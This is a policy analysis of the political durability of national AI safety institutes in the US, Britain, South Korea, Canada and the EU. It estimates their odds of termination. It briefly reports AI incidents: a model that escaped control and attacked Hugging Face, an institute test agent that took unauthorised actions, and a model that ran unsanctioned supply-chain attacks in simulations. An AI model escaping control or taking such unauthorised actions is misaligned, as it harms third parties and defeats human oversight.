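Some members want to go further than any of these proposals. H.R. 9363 allows but doesn't require the secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department. According to Transformer, lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, Defense or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing American products for dangers.

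### Who defends the center

The center's supporters include companies, advocacy groups and members of both parties, but they want different things from it.

The AI companies want a competent government body that tests their models without regulating them. OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for the center. Companies that sign agreements get free expert testing and a single office to deal with. H.R. 9363 would also prevent governments at every level from using the information these companies share to regulate the activity it concerns. The companies' support could weaken if the center gained real power over them.

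*Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, collects statements from five organisations that endorsed the Young–Cantwell bill. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wants NIST to set the standards that other countries follow, and complained that the center had a tenth of the British institute's money. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours new technology, likes the voluntary approach. The Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill as a first step towards laws on how AI affects workers and families. Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed cooperation between government, industry and universities, and SeedAI made a similar case for lasting public institutions.

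China is the strongest shared interest in Congress. Budd and Khanna disagree about a great deal, but both want the center to keep publicly examining Chinese models. Safety failures at American companies have also strengthened the case for the center. In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte told Kratsios that the incident showed "the urgency of CAISI's mission".

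The center has broader support than the Office of Technology Assessment had in 1995, and some of its supporters are extremely rich. But few of them would suffer much immediately if it closed. Companies can test their own models, pay private firms to test them, or send the models to the British institute, and no law requires a government test before a model is released.

The center's position could change. Reuters describes it as part of the administration's framework for testing advanced models before companies release them, and Transformer reports that it may have a "crucial" role in new voluntary standards. If companies came to need the center's results to sell or release a model, its position would be closer to that of the Congressional Budget Office, which survived 1995 because Congress could not do without its estimates.

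## AI institutes in Britain, South Korea, Canada and the European Union

No statute protects the American center, and its director has no fixed term. South Korea, by contrast, passed a law covering its institute a month after opening it, and European Union legislation assigns duties to the EU AI Office. Britain and Canada let ministers decide what happens to their institutes.

### Britain: three prime ministers and a new home

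Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, the institute's mission was to reduce the chance that sudden progress in AI would catch Britain and the rest of the world off guard. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was not established by an act of Parliament, so a minister could have closed it at any time by administrative decision.

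James and colleagues found that British ministers tend to terminate agencies that earlier ministers created. By that measure, the British institute has been in danger three times.

| Date | Change at the top | What happened to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Labour beat the Conservatives; Keir Starmer replaced Sunak, and Peter Kyle replaced Michelle Donelan as technology secretary | Kept, and renamed in February 2025 |
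| September 2025 | Liz Kendall replaced Kyle | Kept, with the same name and mission |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour prime minister, and Kendall left the government | Moved to the Cabinet Office |

Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, so when it took power in 2024, it wanted the institute to do more. The change of party was therefore less dangerous to the institute than it looks.

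Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), by ADS, a trade association for defence and aerospace companies, explains that the new name reflected a focus on national security and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Renaming an agency may give a new minister an easy way to make a mark without closing it.

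A bigger upheaval came on July 20, 2026, when Burnham became prime minister and scrapped the whole of DSIT (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). Science went to the business department and most digital policy to the culture department. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Technology companies complained that the reorganisation would distract officials for at least a year, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议*, 2026).

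The institute outlived its parent department, DSIT, which had lasted about three and a half years. The institute kept its name and work, so the move was not a termination.

The institute also kept many of the same people. In September 2026 Jade Leung, who had become its chief technology officer under Sunak, was promoted to vice-chair and became security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Lord Vallance, who was science minister until DSIT closed, chairs the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, used to advise Sunak on AI.

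### Money, staff and a public mistake

Britain's AI Security Institute has grown under both parties. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 technical staff a year later. Its budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year, many times the American center's $10 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money would cover.

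That increase came shortly after the institute had made an embarrassing mistake. During a routine test of hacking skills, an AI agent that the institute had deliberately given internet access took unauthorised actions. In September the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He said standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

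Public failures had helped end the UK Border Agency and Public Health England. The institute reported its own failure, and ministers evidently still trusted it. They may also have found it hard to punish the institute for an accident that showed why its research was needed.

The institute still publishes findings about the American models that most people use, which the American center had largely stopped doing. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

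It can also give the government unwelcome news. On November 29 its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was. They added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the institute publish it. He also credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

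A Labour prime minister's praise for a Conservative predecessor is good evidence that the institute has support in both parties. But a less sympathetic prime minister would not have to publish such a letter.

### The statute that has not arrived

Labour ministers originally planned to establish the institute in law. eWeek reported that their AI bill would make the institute an "arm's length government body". The campaign group ControlAI notes that, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals it published in January 2025, the government promised to make the institute a statutory body.

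The government then became less enthusiastic about the idea. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), then a junior minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. In October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing the institute's commitment to research.

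Pressure for a law grew again in 2026, after the incidents with AI agents. According to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the government declined in September to support a Labour MP's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI but was open to narrower measures. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider adding protections against AI risks to a cybersecurity bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). None of this would give the institute a legal basis, and by the end of November the government had not introduced a bill that would.

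MPs from three parties criticised the gap that month. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that Britain has no law on the safety of the most advanced AI and that the institute is not a regulator. The institute relies on companies' cooperation, so it isn't guaranteed to see new models before their release. The committee wants the government to fill ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models.

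ControlAI would go further and make the institute an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Greasley and Hanretty's results suggest that becoming a regulator could help it survive, but expert bodies also seemed to have some protection, so the gain might be small. Companies that now share models freely might also be more guarded with a body that could punish them.

A statute that gave an institute no regulatory powers would mainly delay its abolition, as it did for the Audit Commission, perhaps long enough for a new minister or government to reverse the decision.

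### When another government cuts off the work

The most serious threat to the British institute so far came in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute regained access after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted.

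The five supposed protections are meant to protect an agency from its own government, so none would have helped much here. A British law could require companies to share a model before selling it in Britain. But the companies that build most of the leading models are based in the United States or China, and if their own government told them not to share a model, they might sell it in Britain later or not at all. The institute could then keep its budget and staff but lose its most distinctive work, a hollowing out that British ministers would not have chosen.

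Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to support British companies that test AI systems for paying customers, an industry they say already employs 12,500 people. The institute could help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and a national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. Several other national institutes already use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect.

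Cavanaugh and Camilleri mainly want to keep the institute useful, but their plan would also give it an organised clientele. Its main clients now are ministers and security officials, who can defend it only while they are in office, and AI companies, which could manage without it. Certified testing firms would have more to lose if it closed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the new duties could overstretch its technical staff.

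### South Korea: a law that permits an institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on November 27, 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. President Yoon Suk Yeol was a conservative, and the opposition Democratic Party controlled the National Assembly. Six days later Yoon declared martial law, and the Assembly soon impeached him.

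During this crisis, on December 26, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. The act promotes the AI industry and sets rules for some uses of AI. Article 12 covers the safety institute and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate them.

The South Korean institute has a basis in statute, which the British and American bodies lack, but the wording is weak. The law says the science minister "may" operate an institute and the government may fund it. A hostile minister could therefore close the institute or leave it unfunded without repealing the law. The Trump administration emptied USAID even though that agency had a much firmer statute.

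Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election in June 2025. His government wanted to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and it chose not to impose fines under the act for at least a year after it took effect in January 2026. It kept the institute and its legal mandate, and the science ministry continued to fund it. The institute had opened with a small staff and planned to grow to about 30 people.

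Lee was an unfriendly president by the survival studies' measure, but his party had held a majority in the Assembly that passed the act, so his own side had voted for the institute he inherited. Its survival fits equally well with the theory that bipartisan origin protects an agency and with the simpler idea that nobody in power wanted to close it.

### Canada: a small budget with an end date

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It is part of the federal industry department, and no statute establishes it. Much of its research is done at the National Research Council and through grants from CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy. Few people therefore work for the institute itself, and a minister could end it by not renewing the grants.

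Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March 2025, then won an election in April. Three ministers were responsible for the institute within about two months. The third, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said he would emphasize AI's economic benefits more and regulation less.

The Canadian institute kept its five-year budget and its research mandate. In July 2025 it joined the British institute in funding research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The multi-year budget has probably helped, because a new minister doesn't need to decide every spring whether to continue funding the institute. But the money is due to run out around 2029, and a government that wanted to close the institute could then choose not to renew it. A broader AI bill that might have given Canada a permanent regulator died in January 2025, when Trudeau suspended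 Parliament.

Carney's first year was a mild test, because the Conservatives, who might have had more reason to cut a Liberal program, lost the election.

### The European Union: protected duties, unprotected office

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of these bodies, although the law protects its work better than the office itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, established the office by its own decision in January 2024, within the department that handles digital policy. Later that year the EU adopted the AI Act, a regulation that refers to the office throughout but says these references mean the Commission.

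The Commission could therefore rename the office, split it up or merge it with another unit, much as an American department moved the Administration on Aging. But some part of the Commission would still have to carry out the office's duties, which include supervising companies that build general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

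Taking those duties away would require new legislation. The Commission would normally have to propose it, and it would need the approval of a majority in the European Parliament and of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Parliament approved the original act by 523 votes to 46. An opponent who won an election in one country would have little chance of removing the duties alone.

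The leadership above the office has changed once. A new Commission began work in December 2024, after elections that moved the Parliament to the right, and Henna Virkkunen took over digital policy. Ursula von der Leyen remained president, so this was much less than a full change of government. The office had more than 125 employees by 2025. Its money comes from the EU budget, which follows a seven-year plan that national governments must approve unanimously. The current plan ends in 2027, so the negotiations over the next one will show how much those governments value the office.

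In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act. The proposal would weaken the Act by delaying some of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, after complaints from industry. Reopening a law is risky for any body that depends on it, but this proposal would strengthen the Commission's own AI Office by giving it more systems to supervise.

### Too few cases, and too friendly

The table compares the four bodies with the American center.

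| | Britain | South Korea | Canada | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Statute that permits an institute | Ministers' decision | Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act | Department's decision |
| Funding source | Government budget | Science ministry, through ETRI | Five-year federal commitment | EU budget | Yearly appropriation |
| Main clients | Ministers, security officials, AI companies | Science ministry, South Korean companies | Government, researchers | Commission, national regulators | AI companies, security officials |
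| Founding coalition | Conservatives, with Labour support | Conservative president; both main parties voted for the law | Liberals | Large majority across parties and countries | Democratic administration, with no vote in Congress |
| Stated mission | Security risks of advanced AI | Evaluating and reducing AI risks | Research on AI safety | Enforcing the AI Act, promoting trustworthy AI | Industry contact, security risks, foreign models |
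| Changes of government survived | One between parties, one within Labour | One between parties | One within the Liberals | New Commission, same president | One between parties |

All five have survived, which may seem to show that such institutes are safe with or without a statute. But by December 2026 they had existed for a combined total of only about 13 years. If each had a 4% chance of ending every year, roughly the average for Lewis's American agencies, the chance that all five would still exist is

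0.96¹³ ≈ 0.59

At the 7.4% yearly rate that Greasley and Hanretty found in Britain, the chance that all five institutes would have survived is 37%. At a yearly risk of 20%, it is still about 5%. An agency with a 20% yearly risk has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years, so the record so far is compatible with these bodies being either safe or in serious danger.

We also can't tell from five survivors which protections work. To learn whether a statute helps, we would need to see some institutes close and check whether those with statutes closed less often. Even a closure would be hard to attribute to any one feature, because the five differ in many other ways. For example, the EU office is a regulator with a large legal mandate, while the Canadian institute mostly funds research.

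Governments created all five institutes in the table within about a year, during the same wave of concern about AI, and most of the institutes want access to models from the same few American companies. They are therefore not independent cases, and a change in the US government's attitude or a loss of public interest in AI risk could hurt several of them at once. The five are also only a selection, since other countries, such as Japan and France, have similar bodies.

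The biggest limitation is that none of the institutes has yet faced a government that came to power wanting to close it. Only three of the five have been through a change of governing party. In Britain and South Korea, the incoming party already supported the institute's work, and in the United States, the new administration found its own uses for the center. Britain's next general election is due by August 2029.

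## Estimating the survival chances of national AI safety institutes

We can't estimate how long AI safety institutes last from five young ones that have all survived, so we have to use data from older and mostly larger agencies. The best data are on American agencies, so the US center is the easiest institute to work through.

### Has the US center already died?

*AI Governance* (2026), a paper from the think tank Technology Policy Institute, describes the US AI Safety Institute as "dismantled and repurposed" and concludes that bodies inside government are politically fragile.

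Lewis would disagree about "dismantled". Under his rule, an agency whose work continues has died only if its name, location and functions have all changed:

- **Name:** changed twice.
- **Location:** unchanged. The center is still part of NIST, even if some of its officials move to the White House.
- **Functions:** partly changed. It pays more attention to foreign models and to industry, but it still tests models under voluntary agreements.

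The center has therefore survived. Carpenter and Lewis used a stricter rule, counting an agency as terminated only if its personnel and organisation had also changed, and the center seems to have kept some key people. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became its head of AI safety under Biden, still had that job in July 2026, according to Transformer.

Lewis's rule could also count an institute as terminated when it becomes stronger. The draft Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST, rename it and let it license auditors. Lewis would probably count that as a termination, even though the center would have more power and up to ten times the funding.

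Lewis's data might not have included the center, since he left out research bodies and very small offices. Small offices can disappear with little notice, so they may be at higher risk than the agencies he counted.

### A worked example

We assume that an agency with a statute has a 2.5% chance of ending each year when the president comes from its founder's party and government is divided. The data give this rate some support. Lewis's agencies ended at an average rate of about 3.8% a year, and about half the agency-years in Carpenter and Lewis's version of the data belong to agencies with statutes. If a statute roughly halves the risk, the annual rate is about 2.5% for agencies with one and about 5% for the rest. These rates are averages that include years with unfriendly presidents and unified government, so 2.5% is probably a little high for the conditions assumed here.

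The hazard ratios from 2002 then give the other yearly risks:

- no statute, friendly president: 2.5% ÷ 0.48 ≈ 5.2%
- statute, unfriendly president: 2.5% × 1.68 ≈ 4.2%
- no statute, unfriendly president: 5.2% × 1.68 ≈ 8.7%

To get the risk over four years, we multiply the yearly chances of survival and subtract the result from 1. For an agency with no statute and an unfriendly president, this gives

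1 − (1 − 0.087)⁴ ≈ 0.31

An agency with a statute has a four-year risk of about 16%. The US center has no statute and began under a Democrat, so the 31% risk applies to it while a Republican is president and government is divided.

The table shows the chance of ending within four years under an unfriendly president, for three starting rates.

| Assumed starting rate | Divided government, statute | Divided government, no statute | Unified government, statute | Unified government, no statute |
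|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 10% | 19% | 18% | 35% |
| 2.5% a year | 16% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| 4% a year | 24% | 45% | 43% | 72% |

For a body without a statute, the estimate ranges from 19% to 72%, depending on who wins elections and on the starting rate, which nobody has measured for AI institutes. The two ratios are also uncertain. If the starting rate is exactly 2.5% and the errors in the ratios are independent, the 31% estimate has a 95% range of about 21% to 44%.

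Carpenter and Lewis separated agencies created by departmental order, like the center, from those created by executive order. Using their ratios instead gives a similar figure, 28%.

The center has already survived nearly two years of unified government under an unfriendly president. With the 2.5% starting rate, its yearly risk in that period was about 17%, so it had a 69% chance of surviving two such years. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence that it is safer than these figures suggest. If starting rates of 1.5% and 4% were considered equally likely beforehand, the lower one would now have a probability of about 60%.

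### What the next few years could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). Government will therefore be divided from January 2027, which by Lewis's figures cuts the center's yearly risk from 17% to 8.7%.

That is probably too optimistic. Divided government makes it harder to pass a law closing an agency, but the commerce secretary can close the center without one. Congress could forbid the closure in a spending bill, but Republicans would still have enough senators to filibuster the bill, and Trump could veto it.

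The new majority seems interested in the subject. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lewis's measure would still class the new House as unfriendly, because Republicans controlled the House when the institute began. His coefficient for an unfriendly House would raise the estimated risk by about 30%, which is almost certainly the wrong direction here.

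The center's age is a better reason for concern. It turns five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election, and a new president takes office two months later. Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination peaks near year five. In their year-by-year model, agencies in years four to seven have odds of ending 1.3 to 1.9 times those of agencies more than twenty years old. The 2.5% starting rate averages over agencies of every age, so it may be too low for this period. Some of their other estimates put the peak as late as year twelve, which would be 2035.

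By Lewis's measure, a Republican successor to Trump would be unfriendly to the center and a Democrat would be friendly. But after the center has been renamed twice and has spent four years under Trump, a Democrat might see it as his creation, or want to replace it with a regulator.

Budget size could matter more than any of this. Multiplying the center's 8.7% by 3.3, Boin and colleagues' ratio for agencies with the smallest budgets, would give a 29% chance of ending each year, or 74% within four years. The two studies are too different for their ratios to be combined, but the result shows how much the estimate depends on which findings we apply.

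None of these figures includes hollowing out, because nobody has measured how often it happens. If it were as likely as termination and independent of it, the center would have a 48% chance of avoiding both for four years, compared with a 69% chance of avoiding termination alone. Hollowing out looks more likely than termination for the center, because the White House has already removed a director and restricted what the center publishes without having to defend a closure.

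Few forecasts of AI institutes' survival have been published. The closest is Transformer's judgement in July that the center was sidelined but not under threat. That seems right for the near future, since the administration has found uses for the center and a House committee voted unanimously to write it into law. But its small size, its age and the coming change of president are reasons not to set the estimate far below the calculated risk. A reasonable guess is a 15% to 35% chance that the center is terminated by the end of 2030, and a higher chance that it keeps its name but loses most of its staff or work.

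### An institute under a parliamentary government

The American ratios don't apply to Britain, where ministers face fewer obstacles to closing agencies. Greasley and Hanretty's termination rate of 7.4% a year compounds to 26% over four years, but they defined termination broadly, so this figure is only a rough starting point.

The AI Security Institute faces both of the dangers that James and colleagues identified, new ministers and media attention. If ministers keep changing as often as they did in the 2010s, the institute will get about two new ministers in four years. It already gets far more press coverage than most bodies of its size. It also depends on the government for its money.

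Media attention has helped the institute so far. Burnham used its warning about AI to support his own policy, so closing it now would embarrass him. The 26% estimate is probably too high while he is prime minister, but it could be too low if he loses an election to a party that campaigned against his AI policy.

If Parliament replaced Britain's institute with a new, larger AI regulator, a study that counts mergers as terminations would record the institute as terminated, even if the regulator kept every employee.

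### How to make an institute more durable

The most common advice is to establish the institute by statute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress permanently authorise the American institute, fund it adequately and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. A statute would also answer a complaint from the institute's opponents. Before the 2024 election, National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) called the institute a "shadow agency" that owed its existence to lobbying rather than to Congress.

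If a statute caused the entire difference Lewis found, passing one would cut the center's four-year risk from 31% to 16%. The benefit is probably smaller, because a center that can get a law through Congress already has supporters there. A statute also did little to stop the hollowing out of USAID.

An end date could cancel the benefit of a statute. If we treat the center as temporary because of the five-year limit in H.R. 9363 and apply Lewis's ratio for temporary agencies, its risk would be 0.48 × 3.7, or about 1.8 times its risk without a statute. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Lewis's temporary agencies were set up to finish a particular job, such as cleaning up after the savings and loan crisis. Supporters should still try to remove the limit.

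The drawback of a statute is what its supporters must concede to pass it. The House bill rules out any power to regulate and could make that power harder to add later.

Multi-year funding would protect an institute from a legislature that neglects or turns against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the American center's current funding precarious. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, but only for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Fiscal 2029 ends about eight months after the next president takes office, so the funding would come up for renewal just as the center reached the age when it is most at risk. The consumer bureau's experience suggests that secure funding does little good under a director who doesn't want to spend it. Multi-year funding also would not restrain the executive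 branch, which is the main threat to the American center until 2029.

Private money is another option. *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal from the Biden years, suggests a foundation that could bring in outside support for NIST. The obvious donors for AI testing are the companies that build the models, and the center would have a reason to avoid upsetting them even if they never asked for favours. Testing fees would create the same problem.

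An institute could also move some of its staff out of the civil service. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a research center that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory has a similar arrangement with NASA. The proposed center could pay more than the government does, and a president could not reclassify or lay off its employees directly. But the department could let the contract lapse, or the administration could cancel it quickly, as happened with thousands of USAID awards.

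A duty to publish would make it easier to notice if an institute were being hollowed out. It would also give outside researchers, businesses and Congress published work they would miss if the institute closed. But companies that share models voluntarily might stop if they expected an embarrassing report, and details of a weakness could help attackers. As a compromise, the institute could publish only which models it tested, when it had access and which companies refused. A sudden gap in that list would show Congress that something was wrong without revealing how to attack anything.

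The Office of Technology Assessment published hundreds of reports and was still closed, so publication alone won't save an institute. An institute needs clients who would quickly lose something if it closed. These could include other agencies that buy AI systems, state governments and licensed auditors. But an institute with a few dozen experts could spend so much time on routine work for them that it neglects the most dangerous models.

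The AI companies are the most powerful potential defenders but also the most awkward, because they can end the testing by withholding their models. National Review took their support for the institute as a sign that they were choosing their own regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would weaken the companies' power over testers, but the new body would also need protection from hostile politicians.

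A security mission appeals to both parties, and Brookings wants the American body to concentrate on specific risks to national security and public safety. The record of the arms control and cybersecurity agencies suggests that such a mission protects an agency's work better than it protects the agency itself. An institute that tests only for cyberattacks and weapons also competes with intelligence agencies that have far more money, and more of its results may become secret. It may have to give up subjects such as bias, which the British institute has already dropped.

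Another approach is to avoid relying on one body. *AI Governance* proposes a small institute outside government, with about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year, slightly more than the US center's appropriation. Because it would study companies' incentives and whether their safety rules constrain them, it would not need access to their models, but it also could not replace a testing center. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* suggests putting technical experts in Congress by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment or building something similar. A president could not dismiss these experts, but Congress could end their funding, as it did with the Office in 1995.

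Of these protections, a permanent statute would probably do the most to prevent the American center's closure. The statute would do more to prevent hollowing out if it also required the center to report which models it had tested.

### Signs to watch

Several events would be good reasons to lower the estimate of the American center's risk:

- Congress passes a law that requires the center to exist and has no end date.
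- A spending law gives the center a minimum sum. For 2026, Congress provided "up to" $10 million, as Roll Call reported, which is a limit and not a guarantee.
- The administration has the center check whether companies keep the voluntary safety promises that Trump asked them for in September. According to ABC News, it has not said how it will monitor them.
- A permanent director lasts a year, or the center publishes an evaluation of a leading American model.

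Other events would be reasons to raise it:

- Senior technical staff such as Christiano leave and nobody of similar standing replaces them.
- The NSA takes over the center's tests of cyberattack abilities, or companies begin sending their models only to the security agencies.
- The president's budget asks for no money for the center, or proposes to merge it with another part of NIST.
- A presidential candidate promises to close it. If that candidate wins, the rates above may be a poor guide.

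In Britain, the most useful early sign may be how a new minister talks about the institute in the first few months. A review of its purpose or a plan to merge it into another body would be a bad sign, even if the minister praised its work. Another long interruption in access to American models would also be a bad sign.
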